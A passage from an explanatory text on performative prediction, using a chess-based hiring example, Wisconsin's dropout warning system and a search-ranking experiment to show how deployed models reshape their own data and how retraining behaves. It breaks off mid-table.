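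Another common check is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Each group either gets the same treatment as before or is unaffected by the change. The radiotherapy model fails this check, because it gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival but only 20% survive.

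But the hospital could refit the model to the new data. The model would then give these patients a 20% chance, which is correct for as long as the hospital refuses to treat them. The same happens at the chess employer. In the first year, recruits with a score of 0.30 perform at 0.45, and an auditor could see the discrepancy, but it disappears after a few refits. Calibration is therefore most informative in the first period after deployment, and an auditor who arrives later needs the early records.

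Comparing average outcomes before and after deployment is also unreliable, because other things change in the meantime. At the chess employer, this comparison would not detect the score's effect, because the training budget is fixed and average performance stays the same.

A strict rule can keep people from discovering that it has become wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* imagines a hospital that denies patients a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Stem-cell transplant patients might fall below this line. If the machines later improve enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of these patients gets one. Measuring the rule's effect requires comparing similar people whom it treated differently.

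### Allotting some places by lottery

The most reliable way to get such a comparison is to ignore the score for some people, chosen at random. Suppose the chess employer has reached the limit and hires 1,000 recruits a year. It chooses 100 of them at random, hides their scores from the managers, and shuffles their training places among them. In this group, chess skill still correlates with ability, so the slope is 0.30. Among the other 900, the slope is 0.60. The rule adds the difference of 0.30, and dividing this by the weight in use, 0.60, gives the feedback strength, β = 0.5.

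With these numbers, the difference has a standard error of about 0.1, so an employer using one year's recruits would detect it about four times out of five. Weaker feedback is much harder to detect. If β were 0.1, the slope would settle at 0.33, and the rule would contribute only 0.033 of that. To have the same chance of detecting this contribution, the employer would need about 26,000 recruits, half of them in the lottery.

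The lottery also works when practice and training cancel each other out, so that the slope stays at 0.30 and the rule seems to have had no effect. The lottery group's slope would then be 0.15. Using a lottery doesn't lower overall performance at the chess employer, because training improves everyone's work by the same amount. If some people benefit more from training and the score identifies them, a lottery does lower performance, which an employer may accept in order to learn the rule's effect.

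A lottery among recruits misses some effects. The people in it practised for the chess test like everybody else, because they expected the rule to apply to them. If the company has come to suit chess players, the chess players in the lottery benefit from that too. To measure these effects, the employer would have to choose whole branches at random, announce that those branches don't consider chess, and compare them with the rest. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar design for medicine, in which some doctors get access to a model and others don't.

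American researchers have run such trials of systems that predict which students will drop out of school. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, in which roughly half of the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but just as many suspended students and students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools came to similar conclusions. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow new high-school students to graduation, and schools in the larger one struggled to implement the system, so a better-run system might do more.

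### An experiment on search results

An outside auditor usually can't make a company randomize its decisions. With a search engine, though, the auditor can randomize the rankings without the company's help, because other software can change them on the user's screen.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. One question in the case was how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this loss with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed. Whenever a volunteer searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and chose an arrangement at random. Some arrangements left the results unchanged, some swapped two of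 the top three, and some removed advertisements or shopping boxes. A volunteer who repeated a search got the same arrangement.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each volunteer's first four days, when people might have behaved unusually, and pages that the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. On Google, the top result got 43% of the clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was swapped with the second result, a fall of 44%. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. In searches that normally bring up a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing boxes and advertisements above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

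Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked pages by their past clicks, those clicks could therefore seem to confirm its ranking even if the order was wrong. But Google's order also reflected what people wanted, because its original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there.

How much a change in clicks affects a business also depends on how much of its traffic comes through the search engine. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They calculate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic by making small changes to its results page.

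The researchers had approached the volunteers personally, so the sample doesn't represent search users in general, although the Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain when a result dropped two places. The effect on Bing seemed even larger, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches. The method also assumes that seeing an altered page doesn't change how somebody uses later ones, which is plausible for small, occasional swaps that nobody notices. If a search engine permanently worsened its order, however, people might learn to look further down, and demoted results could lose fewer clicks.

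### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

When nobody will hold a lottery, a cut-off can approximate one. Suppose the chess employer gives a training course only to recruits with a rating of at least 1. Recruits with ratings of 0.99 and 1.01 have nearly the same ability, so if those just above the cut-off perform 0.3 better than those just below it, the course is probably the reason. Since few people are that close to the cut-off, analysts usually take everybody within a narrow range around it, fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

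*Performative Power* (2022) uses a result of this kind from an earlier study of search advertising. The study found that an advertisement in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per display than it would have got in the second slot. Advertisements in the second slot averaged 0.023 clicks per display, so the top slot increased clicks by 21%.

The comparison assumes that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly at the cut-off. This assumption would fail if applicants could practise until they reached exactly 1, or if examiners raised their favourites' scores above the cut-off, as New York's teachers did. An analyst can look for an unusually large number of people just above the cut-off and check whether the people on both sides are alike in other respects. If the company also pays more to recruits above the cut-off, the gap includes the effect of the pay. The result applies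 only to people near the cut-off, and the course might do much less for somebody with a rating of 3.

### A school dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's school authority ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year it predicted each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student and their school, such as attendance, test results and family income. Officials set a threshold of 78.5%. The system labeled students high-risk if their predicted chance was more than about 3 percentage points below the threshold, low-risk if it was more than about 3 points above, and moderate-risk otherwise. About 11% of students were labeled high-risk, and the state recommended that schools attend to them first.

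Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 eighth-graders from four cohorts. The system sorted them well, since 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But a high-risk label is meant to bring students help so that they graduate on time after all. To test whether the label had this effect, the researchers compared students who barely received it with students who barely avoided it.

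| Change of label | Students within one point of the line | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| From low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The labels may have helped or had no effect. Students on the two sides of each line had similar backgrounds, and the number of students did not bulge at either line. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate depends on the range of scores used. It rose to 5.7 points when Perdomo and colleagues halved the range around the high-risk line and fell to 2.4 when they doubled it.

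Four year groups from an entire state included too few students near the high-risk line for this test. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study would need roughly 7,700 such students for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take about sixteen year groups at the same rate.

It's also unclear what schools did in response to a high-risk label. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received. So if the labels had no effect, we can't tell whether the help failed or the schools gave none. Perdomo and colleagues included only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year, but the login records begin in 2018, when all four year groups had already started high school. Some of these districts may not have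 looked at the scores when it mattered.

The system consistently underestimated students' chances of graduating. White students with a predicted chance of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Most of this 45-point gap probably comes from errors in the model, because it is much larger than the estimated effects of the labels. Schools could also have produced a gap in this direction by helping the students they were warned about. The gap was smaller for students of colour, who graduated 80% of the time when their predicted chance was about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached white students before students of colour who were equally at risk.

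Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores at all. They fitted one model using only facts about schools and districts, and another that added facts about each student. Among the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk, 68% of those selected by the simpler model graduated on time, compared with 61% of those selected by the fuller model. They argue that if help raised each selected student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the state's graduation rate would rise by the same amount with either list. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Using the simpler model would also leave out struggling students in good schools.

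### Predicting outcomes from features and scores

Suppose a company has no lottery and no useful cut-off but has kept every score it used. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an analyst can measure the effect of the scores by fitting a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the recorded score. If this works, the weight on the score is β.

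It fails with the chess records. At the limit, average performance is 0.3C + 0.5 × score, and the score is always 0.6C. But 0.6C + 0 × score fits the data equally well, and so does 0 × C + 1 × score. Depending on which of these the software returns, the analyst would conclude that the scores have no effect or that they account for everything. More records don't help, because recruits with the same chess skill always had the same score.

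Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the score is an exact function of the features, unless the analyst can assume more about how the features and the score affect the outcome. In one of their simulations, the second model put all its weight on the score. When they switched to a different scoring model, the second model's predictions were worse than those of a model that did not use the scores.

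The employer can solve this problem by adding a random number to each score before acting on it and recording the result. Recruits with the same chess skill then get different amounts of training, and the employer can estimate β from the differences in their performance. The random numbers change each recruit's training only slightly, so the test needs many people. With 1,000 recruits and random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate of β has a standard error of about 0.1. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the standard error is about 0.3, and the employer couldn't reliably distinguish a β of 0.5 from 0.

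Analysts can also test scores that come in steps, such as grades from A to D. Chess skill varies smoothly while training jumps from one grade to the next, so the analyst can make a cut-off comparison at each boundary. To apply the result to people far from a boundary, the analyst must assume that a better grade adds the same amount to the outcome whatever a person's chess skill.

The last possibility is a score that depends on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome otherwise would. Suppose the score is 0.6C + 0.1C², and performance without the training would rise with chess in a straight line. Any curve in performance must then come from the training. If performance in the records follows 0.6C + 0.05C², then β = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. This method is the most fragile, because the analyst has to know that performance would rise in a straight line without the training. If the best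 chess players are exceptionally able, performance would curve upwards even without it.

All three results assume that the scores don't change people's features, that nobody's outcome depends on another person's score, and that the features cause the outcome. The last assumption is false in world 1, where chess only reflects ability. This does no harm when the employer adds random numbers, because those numbers are unrelated to ability. It is a more serious problem if applicants practice chess in response to the model, because data from one year may then not describe how the next year's applicants will perform under another model.

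Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on US census records with artificial effects of known size added. The method recovered these effects when its conditions held, but this doesn't show how often those conditions hold in practice. The researchers also point out that public datasets rarely include the scores that were in use when the data was generated. A company that wants to be able to run this test later should store each score as it was at the time of the decision, including any random number added to it.

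Perdomo and colleagues also tried the method in Wisconsin. The state refitted its model every year, so students with the same features could get different scores in different years, and the researchers treated these differences as if they were random. Adding the scores and labels to a model that predicted graduation left its average squared error unchanged at 0.052. But the test had little chance of finding a modest effect. Even if the state had assigned labels by tossing a coin, an effect of 4.8 percentage points would have reduced the squared error by only about 0.0006, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.002 in each error.

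### Comparing successive retrained models

An employer that kept none of the scores but still has the weights of its successive models can use Hardt's method, which divides one rise in the slope by the rise before it. At the chess employer, this gave β = 0.075/0.15 = 0.5. The method takes little work, but a change in the job or the applicants between the two years distorts the estimate.

Suppose the part of the slope that doesn't come from the rule changes by d between the first year and the second. The second rise is then 0.075 + d, and the estimate of β becomes 0.5 + d/0.15, so a small d produces a large error. If the company takes on harder work and ability begins to matter more, d might be 0.05. The estimate would then be 0.83, and the employer would expect the slope to settle at 1.20, when it will actually settle at 0.70. Applicants might also hear about the rule and start to practise,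 so that chess reflects ability less well and d is −0.075. The second rise would then disappear and the estimate of β would be 0, so the rule would seem to have no effect.

The employer can check for such changes by using the same weight for two years in a row. If only feedback affects the slope, it will be the same in both years. If the slope differs by more than chance would explain, either something outside the rule has changed or people are still adjusting to the rule, and the estimate isn't safe to use.

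Even if nothing else changes, the estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.28 with 1,000 recruits a year, so the data would be compatible with anything from no feedback to a β of about 1. The lottery with 100 recruits gives a standard error of about 0.18 from a single year. A change in the economy would also affect both of its groups.

Chance errors also carry over from one model to the next. If the first year's slope comes out by chance at 0.49 instead of 0.45, the employer uses 0.49 as its weight, and the next slope will average 0.545 instead of 0.525. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate confidence intervals that allow for this. An ordinary 95% interval allows only for chance error from the latest year's recruits. After many years of retraining at the chess employer, about 91% of such intervals would contain the value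 at which the slope settles. If β were 0.9, only about 61% would.

Gao and colleagues likewise found in simulations that ordinary intervals could miss the settled value far too often. To calculate better ones, an analyst has to vary the deployed model slightly and estimate how strongly the data respond. Gao and colleagues assume that people respond to a given model in the same way every year, so their intervals account for chance but not for a changing economy.

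### Symptoms and tests

The numbers in this table are those of the chess example, where the slope was 0.30 before the rule.

| What the records show | Possible causes | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The slope rises after deployment | High scorers get training that works, or the job has changed and ability matters more | A lottery. The slope in the lottery group is 0.30 if training is the cause, and higher if the job has changed. |
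| The slope falls after deployment | Applicants practise for reasons unrelated to ability, or low scorers get extra help | A lottery. The slope in the lottery group is also low if practice is the cause, and 0.30 if the help is. |
| The slope stays the same | The rule has no effect, or practice and training cancel out | A lottery. The slope in the lottery group is 0.30 if the rule has no effect, and lower if the two cancel out. |
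| People with poor scores do better than predicted | They got help that worked, everybody's prospects improved, or the model was wrong from the start | A cut-off comparison. Only help that depends on the score produces a jump at the line. |
| Managers give high scorers better ratings | Their work is better, or the managers are influenced by the score | An assessment by somebody who doesn't know the scores. |
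| The slope is above 0.30 even in the lottery group | Ability matters more than it used to, or the workplace has come to suit chess players | A comparison with branches that never used the rule, preferably chosen at random. |
| The slope changes with each retrained model | The rule feeds back into the data, or the applicants or the economy are changing | Another year with the same weight. Feedback alone would leave the slope where it is. |

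## Retraining on data the model has influenced

*Retraining* means fitting a model again on data collected while an earlier version was in use. Companies do it routinely when a model starts to make larger errors, whatever the cause. At the chess employer, where applicants didn't practise, retraining raised the weight on chess from 0.30 to 0.60, where it stayed. Another company's weights might never settle, or they might settle on a model that predicts worse than one the company never tried.

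### Stable and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. This means that no θ′ has a Risk(θ′, D(θ)) lower than Risk(θ, D(θ)), where Risk(θ′, D(θ)) is the average error of θ′ on the data that arise while the company uses θ. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, so that no θ′ has a Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) lower than Risk(θ, D(θ)).

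As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, stability is much easier to check than optimality. The company can check stability by comparing its model with every rival on the data it already has. To check optimality, it needs the data that each rival would have produced, which it can generally get only by deploying that rival.

For the chess employer, a weight of 0.60 is both stable and optimal. Training shifts people's performance but doesn't change the unpredictable part, which has a variance of 0.91. The performative risk is therefore 0.91 + (0.3 − 0.5θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.60.

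Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example where the stable and optimal models differ, using a biased coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the model's score. As a chess version, suppose half of the recruits play chess and each recruit either succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). Without a model, 70% of players and 30% of the others succeed, so each group's rate is μ = 0.2 away from 50%. The model gives players a score of 0.5 + θ and everyone else 0.5 − θ. Managers treat people with high scores better, with a feedback strength of β = 0.2 (ε in the paper). A player then succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and anyone else with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ.

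An analyst who fits this model to the old records gets θ = 0.20. Once the company uses the model, 74% of players succeed, so retraining raises θ to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to μ/(1 − β) = 0.25. But the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2β) ≈ 0.33.

| Model | θ | Players' score | Players who succeed | Average squared error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
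| Fitted to the old records | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the importance of chess, which lowers its error by making people's outcomes easier to predict. When a share p of a group succeeds, even a perfectly calibrated score has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Raising chess players' success rate from 75% to 77% reduces this part of the error from 0.188 to 0.179, while overstating their chances adds only 0.004.

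"Optimal" means only that the model has the lowest prediction error. Half of all recruits succeed under each of the three models. The optimal one raises the players' success rate to 77% and lowers everyone else's to 23%, so the company gains nothing except better predictions. An analyst who deployed this model and then retrained would abandon it, because the new records would give θ = 0.27 and further refits would bring θ back to 0.25.

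### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to separate learning from steering. If the company now uses model φ and considers switching to θ, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A company learns by reducing Risk(θ, D(φ)), its error on people as they are now. It steers by reducing the bracketed term, the change in error that comes from people's response to the new model. When the employer switches from the stable model to the optimal one, its error on present data rises from 0.188 to 0.194, but steering reduces the error by 0.011, which more than offsets the rise.

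Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this switch, because the analyst takes the latest data as given and only looks for a better fit. But a company could arrive at the optimal model without meaning to steer anybody, if it tried different versions in different branches and kept the one with the lowest error. Each branch's records include the effect of its own version on people, so the comparison favours versions that make people more predictable. The employer in this example would need about 57,000 recruits on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers hire that many people, but a large online platform has enough users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe similar algorithms, which reduce performative risk by trying small changes to a model and measuring how its error changes.

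Steering can also mean giving people less reason to game a rule. Consider again the applicants who practise for reasons unrelated to their ability, and suppose that the scores don't affect training. The variance from practice is 1 when the weight on chess is 0.30 and 0.25 when it is 0.15. Repeated retraining moves the weight from 0.30 to 0.15, then to 0.24, 0.18 and 0.22, and it settles at about 0.205. The performative risk is lowest at about 0.177, where the employer deliberately gives chess less weight than retraining would, so that people practise less and their ratings reflect ability better. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues point out that in strategic classification, the performatively optimal model is the rule an employer would announce if it correctly foresaw everyone's response.

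In this case, foresight adds little to retraining, since the average squared error is 0.936 at the optimum and 0.939 at the stable weight. Both improve on the original weight of 0.30, which has an error of 1.00, the same as the employer would get by predicting the average score for everybody.

### When retraining converges

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges if a model influences the data weakly enough. Their theorem uses three quantities:

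- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If the weights change by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance you would have to move each point to turn one set into the other.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model. If the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move its lowest point a long way.
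- *Smoothness in the data*, β′, is how much the slope of the error curve can change when a data point moves by 1.

If ε < γ/β′, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. For example, suppose an analyst predicts the same number θ for everyone and minimizes the average of (y − θ)². Then γ and β′ are both 2, so retraining converges if raising the prediction by 1 moves outcomes by less than 1.

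To see why the theorem holds, suppose companies A and B have identical applicants but use different models, a distance r apart. Their data differ by at most εr. Each company then retrains on its own data. B's new model is at the lowest point of B's error curve, where the slope is zero. The slope of A's error curve at that same model is at most β′εr, because the two datasets differ by at most εr. But A's curve gets steeper by at least γ for every unit of distance from its lowest point, which is where A's new model is. The new models are therefore at most (εβ′/γ) × r apart.

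If this ratio, ρ = εβ′/γ, is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two companies' models by at most ρ, so the distance shrinks toward zero. A company that starts at the stable model stays there, so every other company's models converge to it.

Convergence can still take a long time. In the chess example, β has the same role as ρ, so the distance from 0.60 halves every year and falls below 1% of its original size after seven years. If β were 0.9, this would take 44 years. A company can sometimes speed up convergence by changing how often it deploys. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, deploying every small update immediately works well when the model has little influence, but collecting more data before each deployment is faster when its influence is greater.

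Low sensitivity also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the error can change as a data point moves.

The theorem fails in general if you drop any one of its conditions. Suppose an analyst chooses θ between −1 and 1 to minimize the error yθ, so the best choice is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative. Suppose the model barely affects the data, with y = 0.01θ. A model at 1 makes y slightly positive, so retraining moves it to −1. That makes y slightly negative, so retraining moves it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. The error is a straight line in θ, and without curvature, a small change in y can move the best choice from one end of the range to the other.

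Strong feedback can also prevent convergence. If β were 1.5 at the chess employer, successive weights would be 0.30, 0.75, 1.43 and 2.44, and they would grow until the company ran out of training to give. A stable model would still exist, with a weight of −0.60. Under that model, chess players get low scores and so little training that they perform exactly as badly as predicted, since 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.6. Retraining would never reach this model from a positive weight, but an employer that started with it would find that its records matched the predictions.

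Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data contain no sign that another model would have a lower error. In Perdomo's result about forecasts that pass every check, the company that scored every recruit 0.5 had a stable model with the *highest* possible performative risk.

### What happens at a cut-off

Decisions about jobs and training are often yes or no, which can make the data change too abruptly for the theorem to apply. Suppose a company coaches any group of recruits whose predicted success rate is below 40%. Among recruits who don't play chess, 30% succeed without coaching and 50% with it. If the model predicts 30%, they get coaching and 50% succeed. Retraining on that year's records raises the prediction to 50%, so the coaching stops and 30% succeed. Retraining again lowers the prediction to 30%, and the coaching resumes. No prediction is stable,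 because any prediction below 40% leads to a 50% success rate and any other leads to 30%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used a similar example to show that a stable model may not exist.

An optimal prediction does exist, at exactly 40%. This is 10 percentage points too high, but just high enough to keep these recruits from getting coaching, and its average squared error is 0.22. Any prediction low enough to get them coaching has an error above 0.26, because individual outcomes are hardest to predict when half of the group succeeds. A system that minimized its error after deployment would therefore withhold effective coaching.

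Cut-offs don't always cause such jumps. If chess ratings vary smoothly among applicants and the company has a fixed minimum score, a slightly different weight on chess moves only a few people across the line, and the data barely change. The coaching example has a jump because a large group shares one score. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) argues that jumps are common wherever people act on cut-offs, and cites Wisconsin's dropout warnings as a real case. But the estimated jump in graduation there could have been due to chance, so it is weak evidence.

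### Choosing between models at random

Farina and Perdomo deal with jumps by letting the company choose at random among several models. This mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average error on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

In the coaching example, the company could toss a coin each year to choose between predicting 39.9% and 40%. Recruits would get coaching in half the years, and 40% of them would succeed overall. Always predicting 40% would reduce the average squared error on the pooled data by only 0.0001, so the mixture is very nearly stable.

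Retraining can lead to such a mixture if the analyst pools the data from all years instead of using only the latest. With equal numbers of recruits each year, the predictions would be 30%, 40%, 36.7%, 40%, 38%, 40% and 38.6%, and would keep approaching 40%. Choosing at random from all the models used so far then gives a nearly stable mixture.

Farina and Perdomo proved that this approach works however people respond to the models. It uses *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model after each round of data. In the long run, their average error is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so it also holds when the model changes the data. No single model would therefore have done noticeably better on the data that the algorithm's models produced, which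 is the condition for a mixture to be stable.

A stable mixture removes the company's reason to retrain, but it does not make the decisions good. Recruits with identical features get different treatment because of a coin toss. If the coaching is worth its cost, the company should coach all of these recruits every year, regardless of the prediction.

### How hard it is to find a stable model

If the data respond strongly but without jumps, and the weights must stay within limits, at least one stable model exists under mild conditions. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that finding one can be intractable even when ρ is only slightly above 1. In general, the task is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Computer scientists know of no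 efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium and doubt that such a method exists. The task remains this hard even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the weights.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a company that learns only by deploying a model and refitting it may need exponentially more refits as the number of weights grows.

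These results describe the worst case. The chess employer has one weight and could find the stable model by solving a single equation. Even with many weights, if the data shift along a straight line and the weights have no limits, the company only has to solve a system of linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a stable model is as hard in the standard version of strategic classification, but suspect it may be easier.

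Mixtures avoid the computational problem, but the company has to deploy many models to find a stable mixture. With a general no-regret method, halving the remaining instability can require four times as many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a much faster method. The analyst deploys a model from the middle of the range of possible weights and uses the resulting data to find the direction in which the error falls. This rules out a large part of the range. The analyst repeats the process on what remains and then calculates how often to use each deployed model.

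The number of deployments this method needs is roughly proportional to d × log(1/η), where d is the number of weights and η is the remaining instability. Each halving of η therefore adds deployments roughly in proportion to d, and Farina and Perdomo proved that no method can do much better when η has to be small. They have in mind a platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year. An employer that refits ten weights once a year might need about a decade for each halving, and its applicants and jobs would change in the meantime.

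Farina and Perdomo also showed that if ρ is at most 1, the company can replace the mixture with a single model that is stable to the same accuracy, by averaging the weights of the models in the mixture. But their method requires the error to be a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, which excludes most neural networks. Without convexity, even a roughly stable mixture may not exist.

### What survives repeated retraining

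Analysts often use *regularization*, which adds a penalty for large scores or weights when they fit a model. Its normal purpose is to keep the model from fitting noise, but Hardt shows that it can also control feedback. Suppose the analyst minimizes the average of (score − Y)² + δ × score², where δ is the size of the penalty. At the chess employer, each refit then gives a new weight of (0.3 + βθ)/(1 + δ), and the weights converge if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. If β = 1.5, the weight grows without limit when there is no penalty, but settles at 0.3/(2 − 1.5) = 0.60 when δ = 1.

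The resulting scores have the wrong scale. A recruit with C = 1 has a score of 0.60 but performs 1.20 above the average. The scores still rank recruits correctly, which may be enough for selection.

When a model has several features, retraining with a large enough penalty removes a prejudice that is supported only by its own effects. Suppose the company's first model also gives a weight of 0.50 to playing golf, which reveals nothing about ability. Golfers get better training and do better work, so the records seem to support the preference. But with β = 1.5 and δ = 1, each refit multiplies the weight on golf by 1.5/2 = 0.75, and after ten refits it is below 0.03. The weight on chess doesn't shrink to zero, because the part of performance that doesn't depend on the model adds to it at every refit.

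Hardt describes a platform where clicks depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still eventually ranks items by quality. The platform can rescale its scores to the same overall size after each refit instead of using a penalty. By Hardt's bound, scores that start out uncorrelated with quality then reach a correlation of 0.98 within 22 refits.

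This is less reassuring for a proxy such as chess, because the stable signal is whatever the features would predict without the model's influence, whether or not they cause the outcome. In world 1, where ability explains the correlation, that signal is 0.3C, so retraining keeps chess in the model and never reveals that chess contributes nothing to the work.

A good measure of ability would change this. Suppose that β is 0.5 again and the weight on chess has settled at 0.60 when the employer adds an accurate ability test. Chess keeps a weight of 0.30 in the first new model, because the latest recruits got their training on the basis of chess. But chess now adds no information about ability beyond the test, so its weight halves with each refit, to 0.15, then 0.075, and so on toward zero. If the test results correlate only 0.8 with true ability, chess still adds some information, and its weight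 settles at about 0.26, twice the 0.13 it would have without feedback.

Hardt's proof again assumes that the average outcome is the signal plus β times the score, an assumption that fails if applicants cram openings. It also assumes that no model completely removes a type of person from the data. The chess employer meets this condition because it hires everybody, but an employer that rejects everyone below a cut-off does not. Hardt's results for complete refits leave out chance errors, which matter when an employer has few recruits and a weak signal.

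Uneven feedback can also rank recruits in the wrong order. Suppose one recruit has a signal of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, and another has a signal of 0.4 and a β of 0. Without a penalty, their scores settle at 0.60 and 0.40, so the recruit with the weaker signal ranks first. A penalty of δ = 3 brings the scores to 0.086 and 0.10, which restores the right order. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the stable models a company would want to find. Hardt's result shows that this need not happen, but only if the data respond to the model as the proof assumes.

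Language models undergo a similar process when their training data include text that earlier models wrote. Some researchers fear "model collapse", in which successive models lose parts of what human writing contains. Hardt considers a model that learns its training data perfectly, with a fixed share of fresh human text in each round. If that share is 10%, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by 10% per round, so about 22 rounds remove 90% of it. If developers instead keep all the old machine-written text and add new text in the same proportions, the difference after t rounds is proportional to t^−0.1, so halving it requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold. With no fresh human text, this idealized model would not change, but a real model learns from a limited sample and can lose rare words and facts in each round.

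### When earlier models still affect the data

In the basic framework, the data depend only on the model in use now, so an employer that brought back an old model would get the old data back. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment always reacts as if the current model were the first. Real companies don't work like this, because trained staff keep their skills and a workplace that has come to suit chess players doesn't change back immediately.

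Farina and Perdomo describe a model with memory by Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj. If Dₜ is the data in round t and θₜ the model in use, then

Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ),

where α is the share of the data that reflects the current model. Suppose the chess employer fits its model to all its staff, not just the latest recruits, and replaces a quarter of them each year, so that α = 0.25. With β = 0.5, the slope after the first year is 0.3375 instead of 0.45. The weight still settles at 0.60, but closing 90% of the gap takes 18 years instead of four. If the employer then drops the rule, the slope among its staff falls only to 0.525 in the first year.

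Memory also distorts estimates of β made by dividing one rise in the slope by the previous rise. That ratio is now 0.875, although β is 0.5, so an analyst using it would conclude that the rule produces seven eighths of the final slope when it produces half.

Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic study another extension, in which only part of the data responds to the model and the rest comes from a source the model can't affect. For example, a company might train its model partly on records from firms that don't use the score. The outside data can also change over time, so the model's weights may keep changing even after people have finished adjusting to it.

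Farina and Perdomo extended their guarantee for no-regret algorithms to data that can depend in any way on all past models. In the long run, no single model would have had a noticeably lower average error than the company's models on the data it collected. But the guarantee doesn't cover the data the company would have collected had it used a different model from the start. After ten years of adapting to chess players, the company could meet this standard every year, even if another rule would have led to a workplace where chess made no difference.

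## Choosing a selection rule and deciding whether to use one

A more accurate model is not always more useful. The chess employer's rule for choosing whom to train raised the correlation between chess and performance, but choosing people by lottery would have produced the same total performance and changed only who gained.

### Who benefits most from being selected

Suppose instead that a training course helps some recruits more than others. Half of the recruits are new to the work and half have done it before, regardless of their chess. Without the course, the newcomers perform 0.4 below the others. The course teaches what experienced people already know, so it raises a newcomer's performance by 0.4 and does nothing for the others. The company has places for half of the recruits.

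| Who gets the course | Gain in average performance | Correlation between chess and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0.30 |
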